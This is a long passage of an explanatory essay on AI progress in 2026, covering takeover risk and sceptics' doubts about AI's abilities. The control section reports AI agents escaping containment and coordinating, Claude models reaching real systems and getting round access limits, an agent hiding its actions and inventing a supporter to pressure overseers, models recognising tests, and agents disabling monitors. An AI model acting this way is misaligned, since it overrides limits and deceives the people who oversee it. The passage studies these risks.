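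That seems the most reasonable reading of the evidence. One year of faster progress at one company shows that AI can speed up AI research, which many informed people doubted at the start of 2026. It is much weaker evidence about the balance between effort and difficulty, because a speed-up that will soon fade can look the same in its first year as one that will keep accelerating. Davidson adds that full automation of AI research would make progress much faster even without an intelligence explosion. In his introduction to Naam's essay, Noah Smith goes further and expects the AI of 2040 to look "godlike" whether Davidson or Naam is right.

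## Could AI systems become impossible to control?

Faster AI research would give developers less time to find out whether they can control what they build. Whether they would lose control depends on what the systems try to do and how much people let them do.

Paul Christiano, who helped invent the method of training AI on people's ratings of its answers, described the worst case in lectures in Toronto in November 2026, as reported in *Driverless* (Wells, 2026). In an "AI takeover", as he defines it, AI systems pursue goals and "call the shots", and anyone who wanted to stop them would be as helpless as a private citizen trying to stop the US military. Control can also fail in small ways, as when an agent ignores an instruction until someone switches it off. Such small failures have already happened, but experts disagree about whether people could lose control of AI permanently.

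### The argument in five premises

1. AI companies build systems that pursue goals over long tasks with little supervision.
2. Training strengthens whatever behaviour scores well, which may differ from what the developers meant.
3. Many different goals give a system reasons to keep its resources and avoid correction.
4. Some of these systems will become much more capable than the people who supervise them.
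5. Competition discourages developers from slowing down to fix these problems.

If all five premises are true, a company may build a system that resists correction and that nobody can overrule. The risk comes from the combination, because a weak system with strange goals is a nuisance, and a highly capable system that only answers questions is much easier to control than one that acts.

Few people dispute the first premise, since companies already sell agents that work for hours on their own. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), Yoshua Bengio and his colleagues argue that the danger comes from AI systems pursuing goals. They propose building a "Scientist AI" instead, which would explain the world and answer questions without trying to change anything. The main obstacle is that customers pay for finished work, which gives companies a reason to keep building agents.

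The second premise comes from reinforcement learning, in which systems learn to maximize a score that only stands in for what developers want. In 2016 Jack Clark and Dario Amodei, then both at OpenAI, described a program they had trained to win points in a boat-racing game. It circled a lagoon indefinitely, hitting the same targets as they reappeared, and outscored human players without finishing the race. Grey and Segerie (2025), in *The AI Risk Spectrum*, call this specification gaming, in which a system satisfies its objective as written but not as intended. Field (2026), in *'Sock puppets'*, quotes Geoffrey Hinton making a similar point about human ratings, that a system producing answers people like may not be pursuing the goals those people intended.

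This kind of failure can be hard to detect. Suppose developers reward a coding agent whenever its program passes a set of tests. The agent might learn to write correct programs, or to make tests pass by any available means. It would behave the same way in either case while the tests are good and someone is watching. Grey and Segerie call it a "treacherous turn" when a system looks aligned during training but shows different priorities later, once it is capable enough to act on them.

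Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares hold the most pessimistic version of the argument. In their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they argue that developers grow AI systems rather than design them, so nobody chooses the goals that result. In *Will AI superintelligence kill us all?*, an interview with Soares, Greenberg (2025) calls these goals "alien drives". Yudkowsky and Soares compare training to evolution. Natural selection favoured ancestors who had many surviving children, but it produced people who like sweet food and use contraception. Training could likewise produce goals that have little to do with what developers rewarded. The comparison is imperfect because nobody supervised evolution, whereas developers can examine a half-trained model and change its training.

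The philosopher Nick Bostrom named the third premise "instrumental convergence" in 2012. Very different goals call for the same intermediate steps, such as staying switched on and preventing anyone from changing the goal. An agent told to balance a company's accounts by December can't do so if someone shuts it down in March, so if it can plan ahead, it has a reason to resist shutdown even without a fear of death.

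A simple calculation shows how common such reasons could be. Suppose that shutdown leads to one final outcome, that staying on keeps n other outcomes within reach, and that a system's goal is equally likely to favour any of them. The share of goals that give the system a reason to stay on is then

share = n / (n + 1)

With nine alternatives, the share is 90%. Turner, Smith and colleagues proved a much more general result in *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2021). Such results assume that the system plans perfectly and that its goal could be almost anything, but developers don't pick goals at random, and they can reward a system for accepting shutdown. The results show why an arbitrary goal would usually favour resisting shutdown, but they don't measure how often training produces such a goal.

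In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) combines the second and third premises. He writes that companies train agents to get as much reward as they can, and that this could motivate the agents to seek power, undermine human control and hide the evidence.

Hinton relies heavily on the fourth premise. He compares supervising a much more intelligent system to a five-year-old supervising an extremely tough adult, and says there are few examples in nature of the less intelligent controlling the more intelligent. There are some in human institutions, where ministers direct physicists and company boards direct engineers, but ministers and physicists think at similar speeds and are subject to the same courts.

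Christiano's version of the fifth premise is that if a company slowed down for safety, an adversary could steal its models or methods and race ahead (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*). He therefore wants companies to stop improving their training algorithms until their security is much better, which he thinks would take at least months. He admits that few people share this view. Companies can still take some precautions despite competition. After a series of incidents in 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both reported slowing down reinforcement learning to improve safety, according to *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026). A short delay like this sets a company back much less than the pause Christiano wants.

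### How likely and how soon?

Yudkowsky and Soares think that disaster is almost certain if anyone builds superintelligence with methods like today's, but don't give a date. Hinton told BBC radio in December 2024 that he saw a 10% to 20% chance of AI wiping out humanity within thirty years. He also said in Toronto that superintelligence is closer than he had ever believed. Bengio has argued that even a 1% chance of extinction would be unacceptable, so his case for caution doesn't depend on a precise estimate.

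Christiano has given the most detailed numbers, and they have risen quickly. He used to expect gradual progress (Chivers, 2026, *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning*). The table lists estimates from his September statement, his November lectures and an interview that month with Dwarkesh Patel, in which he spoke as a private citizen.

| Occasion | Period | Assumption about development | Chance of takeover or loss of control |
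|---|---|---|---|
| September statement | One year | All things considered | 4% |
| September statement | Three years | All things considered | 15% |
| November lectures | Three years | As fast as possible | "Something like a coin flip" |
| November interview | One year | All things considered | Nearer 10% than 1% |
| November interview | One year | Full speed, without precautions that slow it much | Significantly more than 10% |

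Christiano's one-year estimate more than doubled in about ten weeks. He cited a run of AI results in mathematics and METR's finding that Anthropic's progress had sped up. Both are evidence about how fast capabilities are growing, and neither shows that AI systems have worse goals than he thought in September. He also warned in September that his numbers were subjective beliefs and didn't come from a model that gives precise or stable estimates. Wilkins (2026), in *OpenAI Board Member Warns Public They Could Be "Dead or Enslaved"*, quotes another figure, "maybe 20 percent" within a year, but that figure also includes people whose lives are disrupted by collateral damage.

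In Patel (2026), in *Paul Christiano*, Christiano also gives about a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year if nobody slows down. Assuming that a takeover that soon would require superintelligence, his figures imply

P(takeover, if superintelligence arrives) > 0.10 ÷ 0.33 ≈ 30%

That is alarming, but far from the near-certainty of Yudkowsky and Soares. Christiano thinks that no current approach has better than even odds of letting people control superintelligence. He hopes that AI systems will help find a better one while they are still improving. Yudkowsky and Soares consider that sort of plan hopeless because people would have to trust systems that may not be trustworthy.

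### Capability is not power

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that greater capability need not lead to loss of control. In their Knight First Amendment Institute essay, they distinguish what a system can do from its power, or its ability to change the world. A system gains power when people connect it to bank accounts, machinery or other software, or when it takes such access for itself. Alignment researchers mostly try to give systems the right goals, but Narayanan and Kapoor would put more effort into controlling how systems gain power, because that can work even if the goals are wrong.

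They also doubt that superior intelligence brings a decisive advantage in most fields. In his World Bank slides, Narayanan attributes people's losses at chess to limits on how much they can calculate, and he argues that most tasks are not like chess. Beyond a certain point, more calculation does little to improve writing, and medical research needs knowledge that only experiments can supply. The essay predicts that AI won't do meaningfully better than trained people with simple tools at forecasting world events or at persuading others to act against their own interests. Breaking into computers looks more like chess, though, because a program can try many approaches and quickly check whether one has worked. An escaped AI system would probably depend heavily on hacking.

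Narayanan and Kapoor argue that control comes from many ordinary safeguards around a system. For example, a company whose AI agent handles payments can stop it from sending large sums, record everything it does, use separate software to look for unusual patterns, and require a person's approval for anything irreversible. The bank sets its own limits, and a court can reverse a fraudulent payment. Most of these measures work without the agent's cooperation, and companies already use them against mistakes and dishonest staff. Narayanan and Kapoor expect controlling AI to become a growing part of people's work.

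Several imperfect safeguards can provide good protection together. If each of three safeguards misses one bad action in ten, and they fail independently, then

chance that all three miss = 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.1%

Assuming that safeguards fail independently is reasonable for many accidents, but not for an agent that searches for a way through. One stolen password might defeat all three safeguards, and the chance that they all fail could then be close to 10%. Much of the disagreement about control stems from this difference. Layers of safeguards handle ordinary accidents and many kinds of misuse well, but Christiano and Kokotajlo worry about an opponent more capable than the people who built the safeguards.

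Narayanan and Kapoor reply that people extend trust gradually. They discuss the paperclip maximiser, an imaginary AI that turns the world into paperclips because someone told it to make as many as possible. They argue that a system that followed orders so literally would cause trouble in small jobs first, and that no sensible firm would then put it in charge of anything important. A treacherous turn would get past this safeguard, because the system would behave well until the stakes were high. They regard such deception as an engineering problem, which developers can address with better tests and monitoring.

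They cite self-driving cars as evidence that competition can reward safety. Uber and Cruise both had serious accidents and left the industry, while the more cautious Waymo came to lead it. Poor safety hurt business because regulators and customers could see the results. The example is less reassuring about the agents AI companies use internally, because these can have broad access to code and computers long before any customer or regulator sees them.

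Narayanan and Kapoor prefer policies that build resilience. Many plans for preventing a disaster would restrict powerful AI to a few approved developers, an approach they call nonproliferation. They think such limits are hard to enforce and concentrate power in companies and governments. In his slides, Narayanan adds that nonproliferation makes shocks much more sudden when they do occur. He and Kapoor would rather strengthen institutions such as the free press and let many people use AI for defence, for instance to find and repair weaknesses in software. Narayanan sums up his view of catastrophic risk as "we have work to do but we're on track".

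Resilience has a limit, because a society can recover from a cyberattack and prepare for the next one but may not recover from an AI takeover. Narayanan and Kapoor answer that drastic restrictions would make things much worse if AI turns out to be a normal technology. Either mistake, too little restriction or too much, could be hard to undo. The right amount depends partly on the probability of takeover, and the two sides disagree most about that probability.

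### Doubts from Pinker and Krier

Steven Pinker disputes the idea that intelligent machines would want power. In *Enlightenment Now* (2018), he argues that people confuse intelligence with a drive to dominate because natural selection produced both in humans. He describes intelligence as the ability to find means to an end, which doesn't determine what the end is. He also finds the usual disaster stories self-contradictory, because an AI clever enough to take over the world would be clever enough to know what its owners meant.

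Pinker is right that intelligence doesn't imply ambition, but the instrumental convergence argument requires only that a system have a goal that shutdown would frustrate. His other objection doesn't account for the possibility that a system could understand an intention without sharing it, just as a tax lawyer may know what legislators intended and still use a loophole.

Séb Krier, who works on policy at Google DeepMind, thinks general AI may not arrive as a single dominant system. In *Distributional AGI Safety* (2025), Tomašev, Krier and colleagues suggest that general ability may first appear across many agents with complementary skills. They propose governing these agents somewhat like an economy, with audits, reputations and rules for transactions. If no agent can do everything, each would have a harder time seizing control, unless the agents cooperate against the people supervising them.

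Williams is sympathetic to sceptics like Pinker and Krier but finds none of their arguments conclusive. He thinks sceptics must accept that the superintelligence view might be right, and that this possibility should weigh heavily in collective decisions.

### Agents that broke their limits

In 2026 a research model at OpenAI escaped containment and gained access to the production systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. X-Risk Daily's *X-Risk Weekly* (2026) reports that OpenAI investigated with METR and another outside organisation, Redwood Research, and found that escaped models had coordinated as a "collective". The incident was one of a series in which agents got into outside computer systems without OpenAI's researchers knowing, according to Ammon News' *OpenAI adds a prominent AI doomer to its board of directors* (2026).

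People who fear loss of control see the incidents as small-scale examples of the second and third premises, because agents pursued their tasks past the limits people had set and removed obstacles on the way. Someone who shares Narayanan and Kapoor's outlook can reply that the agents had too much access, that investigators worked out what had happened, and that better security would prevent a repeat. Both interpretations fit most of the cases. But the incidents are evidence against any claim that leading companies already have adequate safeguards, and the coordination between agents is a reason to doubt that many systems would keep each other in check.

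OpenAI's researchers did not know what the agents were doing. This is a harder problem for Narayanan and Kapoor, because their approach needs monitoring that works when an agent misbehaves. An agent with permission to edit its monitoring software, for example, might turn it off just because it slowed the task down. A company can prevent that by denying the agent access to the monitor, but someone still has to notice the alerts in time.

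Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four security tests in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' real systems. The prompt described a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the environment connected to the open internet. The models also ran without the safeguards on Anthropic's public products. Anthropic said in its report that these safeguards would have blocked the behaviour, according to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026).

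The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* attributes these incidents to the misconfiguration rather than to a model deciding to break out. Mowshowitz (2026) recounts in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* that Anthropic made a similar claim in a letter to Congress but later withdrew it. The company has also written in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* that security tests create "selection pressure" towards persistence and working around obstacles, which is close to the second premise. Even so, the four incidents are weak evidence for either side, because a perfectly obedient agent might have attacked the same systems if it believed the prompt.

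It is hard to estimate how common such behaviour is. Anthropic first found three incidents in about 141,000 transcripts, or one in 47,000. It missed a fourth, from January, until August. A wider search of about 481 million transcripts found the same four and nothing else as serious, or one in 120 million. The second rate is much lower mainly because the wider search included a huge number of other kinds of transcripts, many of which probably gave Claude no chance to reach a real system. The first rate is more relevant, and at that rate a company that ran a million comparable sessions would expect about 21 incidents.

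In October 2026 Anthropic reported in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* that Claude had exploited a software flaw on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, reached restricted data and got around limits on its own web access. Some of the sites involved belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic judged the impact minimal and the behaviour much less severe than in the earlier incidents.

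The October cases did less damage, but some of them are better evidence about what Claude tends to do. Claude worked around fees and access codes, which are plain signs that a site's owner wants to keep some people out. That supports the claim that training can produce agents that treat limits as obstacles. However, all four kinds of action were shortcuts, not attempts to gain lasting power, and doubters can fairly say that such shortcuts are still very far from a takeover.

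Another case fits the third premise more closely. In his Toronto lecture, Christiano described a test of Claude by the UK government's AI Security Institute. The agent published harmful code while pursuing its assigned task, and when people stood in its way, it hid what it had done and invented a supporter to put pressure on them. In Field's account, the agent deceived people to avoid correction, although people had given it the task and nobody had asked it to deceive anyone. A single case can't show how often this happens, but it makes the simplest form of Pinker's view harder to hold, since the agent needed no drive to dominate in order to work against people.

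### Models that recognise tests

Developers also look for misbehaviour in simulations, where it can do no damage. Anthropic's alignment researchers found that leading models took harmful actions in scenarios involving blackmail, corporate espionage and murder. The company has since reported substantial progress on the blackmail tests.

Narayanan and Kapoor's side can argue that such progress is to be expected if misbehaviour is an engineering problem. Those who fear loss of control can reply that the models may only have learned to behave well in tests. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists as one of its limitations that models may recognise tests more often than the company believes.

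A worked example shows how much this matters. Suppose there is a 20% chance that a model is badly misaligned. An aligned model always passes a test. A misaligned one passes whenever it suspects a test, and passes half the time when it doesn't. If m is the misaligned model's overall chance of passing, then after one pass

P(misaligned) = 0.2m / (0.2m + 0.8)

If the model suspects 10% of tests, m is 0.55 and one pass lowers the probability of misalignment from 20% to about 12%. If it suspects 95% of them, m is 0.975 and the probability hardly changes. An honest model may notice that a test looks artificial, so recognising tests isn't evidence of bad goals. But if models often recognise tests, good results are much less informative, so better scores do little to settle the argument.

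Bad results remain informative. When Anthropic's researchers tried a wider range of simulated deployments, they still found models taking harmful actions. That could mean developers are fixing real problems one at a time, or fixing only the problems they know how to test for. Cotra adds that it is hard to tell whether training has simply taught models to game the published alignment benchmarks.

### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

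Anthropic's August report argues that its models probably lack strong hidden capabilities, that severe undetected misalignment is very unlikely, and that safeguards would probably limit the harm from several of the remaining problems. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blog's commentary on the report, notes that the company nevertheless raised its rating of the risk from misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low". In March, METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) had also called the risk from an earlier model very low, though not negligible.

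In October METR published its review of the new argument, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The reviewers' best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk of catastrophe low as of July 2026. They based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities, and less on safeguards or alignment training. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version made them think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

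The review also has limits. Jurkovic and colleagues relied entirely on Anthropic's internal report and describe their work as relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or removed any part of the review, but it made no redactions and the reviewers did not change their conclusions.

Narayanan and Kapoor's supporters can point out that METR, a sceptical outside group, examined one of the most advanced developers and still judged the risk low. Christiano's side can reply that METR judged it low mainly because the models' capabilities are limited, which protects people only until the models improve, and Anthropic's models have recently been improving about twice as fast as before. On this point the review favours Christiano's side. If ordinary safeguards were already providing most of the protection, as supporters of the normal technology view would hope, METR should have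 been able to give them more of the credit. Better safeguards might still succeed, but Cotra says there are no settled methods for measuring whether increasingly powerful systems would try to undermine human control, and that it is hard to put a confident limit on the risk even a few months ahead.

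## Which claims about AI's abilities do sceptics dispute?

METR's reviewers judged the current risk from Anthropic's models low mainly because of what the models still can't do. Sceptics think these limits are more serious, or will last longer, than AI companies suggest. They make three claims, often lumped together as "hype": that language models don't understand what they write, that the method behind them will stop producing gains, and that good test results don't carry over to real work. Each claim needs its own evidence, because how much a model understands need not determine whether it is reliable enough to replace, for example, an accountant.

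### Parrots and an octopus

Emily Bender, a computational linguist at the University of Washington, is the best-known defender of the view that language models don't understand language. In a 2020 paper, she and Alexander Koller imagined two people, stranded on separate islands, who exchange messages through an undersea cable. A clever octopus taps the cable, learns which replies usually follow which messages, and starts answering in place of one of them. It handles small talk well. Then the other person meets an angry bear and asks how to make a weapon out of sticks. The octopus knows the words but has never seen a bear or a stick, so it can't give useful advice.

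A year later, Bender, Gebru and colleagues gave this view its famous name in *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*. "Stochastic" means involving chance, and they described a language model as a system that joins words according to how likely they are to occur together, without reference to meaning. They also warned about the energy that large models use and the prejudices in their training text, problems that don't depend on whether the models understand language.

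Margaret Mitchell, who helped write the paper, restated the argument in March 2026 in *No, “AI” is not a Stochastic Parrot* (Mitchell, 2026). She writes that people associate fluent language with intelligence, so they conclude that a model that writes fluently is intelligent. She calls this an error in logic, and she is right. But her argument rules out only one bad reason for thinking that models are intelligent. It doesn't apply to someone who is impressed because a model found a fault that a team of engineers had missed.

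A language model performs the same operation when it states a fact as when it invents one. In *Artificial or 'Super Intelligent'?*, Sinha (2026) concludes from this that the model has no concept of truth, and that "hallucination" is a misleading word for its mistakes. This is a good reason to check what models write, but the same reasoning would imply that doctors have no concept of truth, because their correct and mistaken diagnoses also come from the same brain.

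In *Artificial Intelligence*, Bender (2026) argues that the term "AI" has never referred to a coherent set of technologies. It covers programs that predict protein shapes, play chess, match faces in photographs and generate text, and grouping them together makes it seem that one technology can do all of this. A program's success with proteins is no evidence that another program can recognise a criminal from a photograph, as some companies have claimed theirs can. Her point applies less well to the newest language models, since a single model can now translate, write software and prove theorems.

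Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna, who wrote the 2025 book *The AI Con*, also host *Mystery AI Hype Theater 3000*, a podcast on exaggerated claims about AI. In *Manifesting the End of Tech Bro Manifestos*, a September 2026 episode, they criticise, among other things, Sam Altman's announcement that the Singularity has already begun.

The dispute over whether models understand depends heavily on what "understand" means. If it means what a system can do, models understand a good deal and are learning to understand more. If it requires a connection between words and experience of the world, no test score could demonstrate it, but then the claim that models lack understanding doesn't help predict which jobs they will fail at. Ray and Guest (2026), in *Contra Literacy-Laundering*, more or less accept this. They write that the issue is not whether language models work but "what kind of working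 is happening and at whose cost", including what people lose when they hand over their thinking. More capable models would not settle that question.

### LeCun's case for world models

Yann LeCun, who won the Turing Award for his work on neural networks, thinks language models are a dead end, though he is not sceptical about AI in general. According to *A toddler beats ChatGPT* (Dina, 2026), he left Meta after 12 years as its chief AI scientist and raised a reported $1 billion for AMI, a company building an alternative to language models.

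The alternative is a "world model", which predicts what will happen if a system takes a particular action. Brown University's *In lecture at Brown, Yann LeCun discusses a new approach to AI* (2026) gives his definition from a talk in April. Written as formulas, the contrast with a language model is

world model: next state of the world = f(current state, action)

language model: next word = g(all the words so far)

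A system with a world model can predict the results of several actions and choose the best one. Animals seem to do something similar. In 1948 the psychologist Edward Tolman showed that rats that had learned a maze could take shortcuts they had never walked. LeCun says almost none of today's AI agents can predict the results of their actions, which makes them bad at choosing actions and possibly dangerous.

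Researchers disagree about whether language models have learned world models from text, and *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey published in October, reviews evidence on both sides. *Why We Need World Models for AGI* (2026) makes a more cautious version of LeCun's argument. A large enough language model may behave as if it plans, but its training doesn't require planning, so the behaviour may break down over long tasks or when the situation changes. In software, this prediction has done badly so far, since the length of task that agents can complete has recently grown eight- to tenfold a year.

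In *From Tokens to States*, Dubois (2026) replies that LeCun distinguishes too sharply between language models and world models. A language model already fits the definition of a world model if the "world" is the text so far and the only possible action is to add a word to it. Researchers can move beyond this simplest case gradually, for instance by training a model to predict several words at once, or a summary of what comes next. If Dubois is right, companies could adopt much of LeCun's approach without starting again. But he adds that each step gives up some of what made language models so easy to improve, above all the internet's huge supply of free training text. Nobody has a comparable supply of recordings that show actions along with their results.

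In November LeCun defended his view with some arithmetic, which IT之家's *杨立昆：仅靠文本训练AI永远无法达到人类水平智能* (2026) reports. A large language model trains on 20 to 30 trillion tokens, which are pieces of text about as long as a word and take up about three bytes each. A four-year-old has been awake for some 16,000 hours, and about two megabytes a second reach the brain through the optic nerve. That gives

text: 30 trillion tokens × 3 bytes ≈ 90 terabytes

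vision: 16,000 hours × 3,600 seconds × 2 megabytes ≈ 115 terabytes

LeCun concludes that a small child has already seen as much data as the largest models have read, and that text alone will never produce human-level AI. The comparison is weak because most of what reaches the eye repeats what reached it a moment before, so the number of bytes is a poor measure of how much there is to learn. Children born blind receive none of this visual data but still learn to talk and reason, though they do learn about the physical world through touch and movement. Companies also no longer train their leading models on text alone.

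LeCun's argument is much stronger when applied to machines that have to act in the physical world. French Tech Journal's *LeCun at RAISE* reports that at a conference in July he called language models "completely useless, essentially" for video and industrial sensor data, and pointed to the lack of household robots and of cars that can drive themselves anywhere. (Waymo's driverless taxis operate only in chosen areas.) After the Riemann hypothesis was proved in November, Meta's head of AI, Alexandr Wang, took the proof as a sign that superintelligence was arriving. LeCun replied that it was odd to call an AI superintelligent when it still can't drive, according to Imperatrice (2026), in *« La superintelligence est en train d’arriver »*.

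*Yann LeCun tient peut-être la preuve* (Cadot, 2026) describes an October paper by LeCun and his colleague Randall Balestriero, in which a small model trained on well-chosen data formed a better picture of the world than a language model 660 times its size. This supports the idea that the kind of data can matter more than the size of the model, but it doesn't show that large models are about to stop improving. LeCun expects slow progress by any route. In April he said that within five years people might at best be convinced that they were on a good path to human-level intelligence.

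### Marcus and the limits of scale

Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor at New York University, has argued for years that companies can't reach AGI just by making models larger. Marcus (2025) wrote in *The most underreported and important story in AI right now* that by February 2025 they had invested about half a trillion dollars on the assumption that more data and chips would be enough, and that this approach had failed. He favours "neurosymbolic" systems, which combine neural networks with software that follows explicit rules of logic.

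Companies have since made progress by continuing to enlarge their models, but also by training them with reinforcement learning, giving them more time to reason and connecting them to other software. Marcus can fairly say that "pure" scaling didn't produce these results. But if his claim is only about pure scaling, it matters much less, because nobody is restricted to that method, and investors and governments mostly want to know whether progress will continue.

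In *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!*, Marcus (2026) calls the proof of the Riemann Hypothesis "truly, genuinely amazing" but gives three reasons why this success may not carry over to other fields. A gifted mathematician guided the work for months. The proof relied on Lean, a program that checks each logical step, which is the sort of rule-following software Marcus wants AI to use. The work also drew on a library of more than two million lines of mathematics that people had already translated into Lean's language, and medicine and business have nothing like it. Marcus compares the proof to IBM's Deep Blue beating the chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, an astonishing feat that led to little else.

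Marcus's comparison with Deep Blue is the weakest part of his case, since Deep Blue could only play chess and Claude does many kinds of work. His point that AI will advance fastest where a computer can check the answer is much better, and some of his opponents come close to agreeing with it. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, who expects the methods behind the proof to make AI very good at "anything you can definitely test". Marcus emphasises how much of life can't be checked this way, while Yudkowsky emphasises that AI research can be.

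### The Tower of Hanoi dispute

In June 2025, researchers at Apple published what seemed to be direct evidence of a limit on AI's abilities. In *The Illusion of Thinking*, they tested "reasoning models", which work through a problem at length before they answer, on puzzles they could make gradually harder.

One puzzle was the Tower of Hanoi, which has three pegs and a stack of discs of different sizes. The player must move the whole stack to another peg, one disc at a time, without ever placing a larger disc on a smaller one. To move n discs, the player first moves the top n − 1 discs to the spare peg, then moves the largest disc, and then moves the n − 1 discs on top of it. The smallest possible number of moves, M(n), is therefore

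M(n) = 2 × M(n − 1) + 1 = 2ⁿ − 1

Three discs need 7 moves, eight need 255 and fifteen need 32,767.

The models did well with a few discs but began to fail at seven or eight, where they broke the rules, repeated themselves or produced invalid sequences. They wrote less reasoning on the hardest versions than on easier ones. Marcus asked in Communications of the ACM whether the study was a knockout blow for language models.

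*Comment on The Illusion of Thinking* (2025) soon offered a different explanation. The Tower of Hanoi takes many moves, but each one is easy to work out. Writing out every move mostly tests whether a model can produce a long list without a slip, and with enough discs the list exceeds the model's maximum answer length. If each move takes ten tokens, fifteen discs require more than 300,000 tokens. When the same models were allowed to write a short program that solved the puzzle, they handled fifteen discs with very high accuracy in under 5,000 tokens. This was only a preliminary test, and the models may have remembered the program, which is a standard textbook exercise.

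Limits on the length of answers can't explain the collapse at eight discs. At ten tokens a move, the full solution would take about 2,600 tokens, well within what the models could write. Apple's researchers also found that the first wrong move usually came after about 40 of the 255 moves. To answer the objection about length, they removed the versions with more than 12 discs, and the collapse remained.

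Still, success can fall steeply without any sudden failure of reasoning. If a model gets each move right with probability p, and its errors are independent, then

chance of a perfect solution = p^(2ⁿ − 1)

A model that gets 99% of moves right would solve five discs 73% of the time, seven discs 28% of the time, eight discs 8% of the time and ten discs almost never. On a graph this looks like a collapse, even though the model is equally accurate at every move. The results therefore fit a problem with reliability as well as they fit an inability to reason, though a 1% error rate would still be too high for work such as accounting.

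A second puzzle, River Crossing, asks the player to get a group across a river in a small boat under rules about who may be left with whom. Some of the versions Apple used had no solution, so the models were bound to fail them. *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025) retested both puzzles. When given only solvable versions of River Crossing, models handled more than a hundred pairs of travellers. They still struggled with the Tower of Hanoi at around eight discs, even with help working step by step.

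Apple's paper included one faulty test, but it also found a real weakness in the models, which make mistakes when they work through a long routine step by step. They can often avoid these mistakes by writing a program instead. Marcus thinks this supports his view, because a program follows explicit rules of the kind he recommends. In *Even more good news for the future of neurosymbolic AI*, he says a later study "very much vindicates" the Apple paper, since a neurosymbolic system used nearly a hundred times less energy than a language model. He also admits that it was a special-purpose system, which leaves open whether the approach would work more generally.

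### Slower with AI, and sure they were faster

Some of the best evidence that test scores can mislead comes from a trial that METR ran in early 2025. Sixteen experienced programmers listed 246 tasks from open-source projects they already worked on, and METR decided at random whether they could use AI for each one. Tasks took 19% longer with AI, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39%. The programmers had expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they still believed it had saved them 20%.

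The models in the trial already scored well on programming benchmarks, but these programmers were working on large projects with unwritten standards. The mistaken beliefs matter at least as much as the delay, because many figures about AI at work depend on people's own estimates of the time it saves them. These include figures that sceptics favour, such as the surveys that found modest time savings across the American workforce.

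The results of a larger METR trial, begun in August 2025, look different. METR (2026) reports that ten programmers from the first trial now took 18% less time with AI, with an interval from 38% less to 9% more. The 47 new participants took 4% less time, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. Both results are consistent with AI making no difference, and METR considers both unreliable because many programmers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some declined to take part, and between 30% and 50% of those surveyed withheld some tasks because they might have to do them without AI. The pay had also fallen, from $150 an hour to $50.

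Suppose a programmer has ten one-hour tasks, and AI would halve the time for five of them and make no difference to the rest. AI would save her 2.5 hours out of ten, or 25%. If she leaves three of the tasks that AI would speed up out of the trial, the trial includes seven tasks and a saving of one hour, or 14%. METR thinks the real gain was probably larger than its estimates for this reason, but it can't tell by how much. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026) reanalysed the data and found a speed-up of 6% overall, 12% on tasks where the programmers had expected AI to help a lot, and 25% for the programmer who gained most.

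Newer evidence from AI companies suggests bigger gains, but it is less direct. In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic's contributors added eight times as much code a day as in 2021 to 2024. Assuming that a line of code is worth as much as it used to be, Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, calculates that coding agents must have more than doubled what each of Anthropic's researchers gets done. Others at METR disagree with this conclusion. Epoch AI, a research group, studied 41 of the main contributors to OpenAI's coding tool Codex. On 8% of contributor-days in the same quarter, they completed work that would have taken an unaided engineer more than 24 hours, up from 2% a year earlier. Epoch AI treats this as an upper limit on the time saved, since without AI the engineers would have built less or chosen other projects.

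Other workers have gained far less. Techtonic's *Emily M. Bender and Alex Hanna, authors, "The AI Con"* (2025) cites a study of 25,000 workers in which users of AI saved an average of 3% of their time. This is compatible with larger gains among programmers at AI companies, who have the best tools, work on tasks a computer can check and know how to use agents. Most other workers have none of these advantages.

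### What 2026 refuted

Evidence from this year contradicts three sceptical claims. The first is that language models can only recombine what they have read and will fail at anything new. Donald Knuth, one of the most respected computer scientists, had been working on an open problem for several weeks when Claude solved it, and he wrote in March that he would have to revise his opinions about generative AI (Willison 2026). The second is that progress was about to stall, but figures from Anthropic and OpenAI show it speeding up. The third is that AI slows good programmers down. This was true of one group METR studied, who used early-2025 tools, but METR no longer thinks it holds.

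Other objections remain strong. Nobody has shown that AI will improve as quickly on tasks where a computer can't check the answer as it has in mathematics and code. Robots are still far behind language models, as LeCun says. Reliability improves more slowly than test scores do, and most workers save much less time with AI than those scores would suggest. These objections concern how uneven and slow AI's progress is, and none implies that it will stop.

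### Williams and responsible scepticism

Dan Williams tries to identify which kind of scepticism about AI is still defensible. "Responsible AI scepticism", as Williams calls it, accepts that AI is advancing rapidly and doubts only the speed and scale of the changes that the superintelligence view predicts. Responsible sceptics don't dismiss models as stochastic parrots, deny that AI can do things it already does, or confidently predict that the technology will hit a wall. They also don't assume that human abilities depend on something mysterious that no machine could reproduce.

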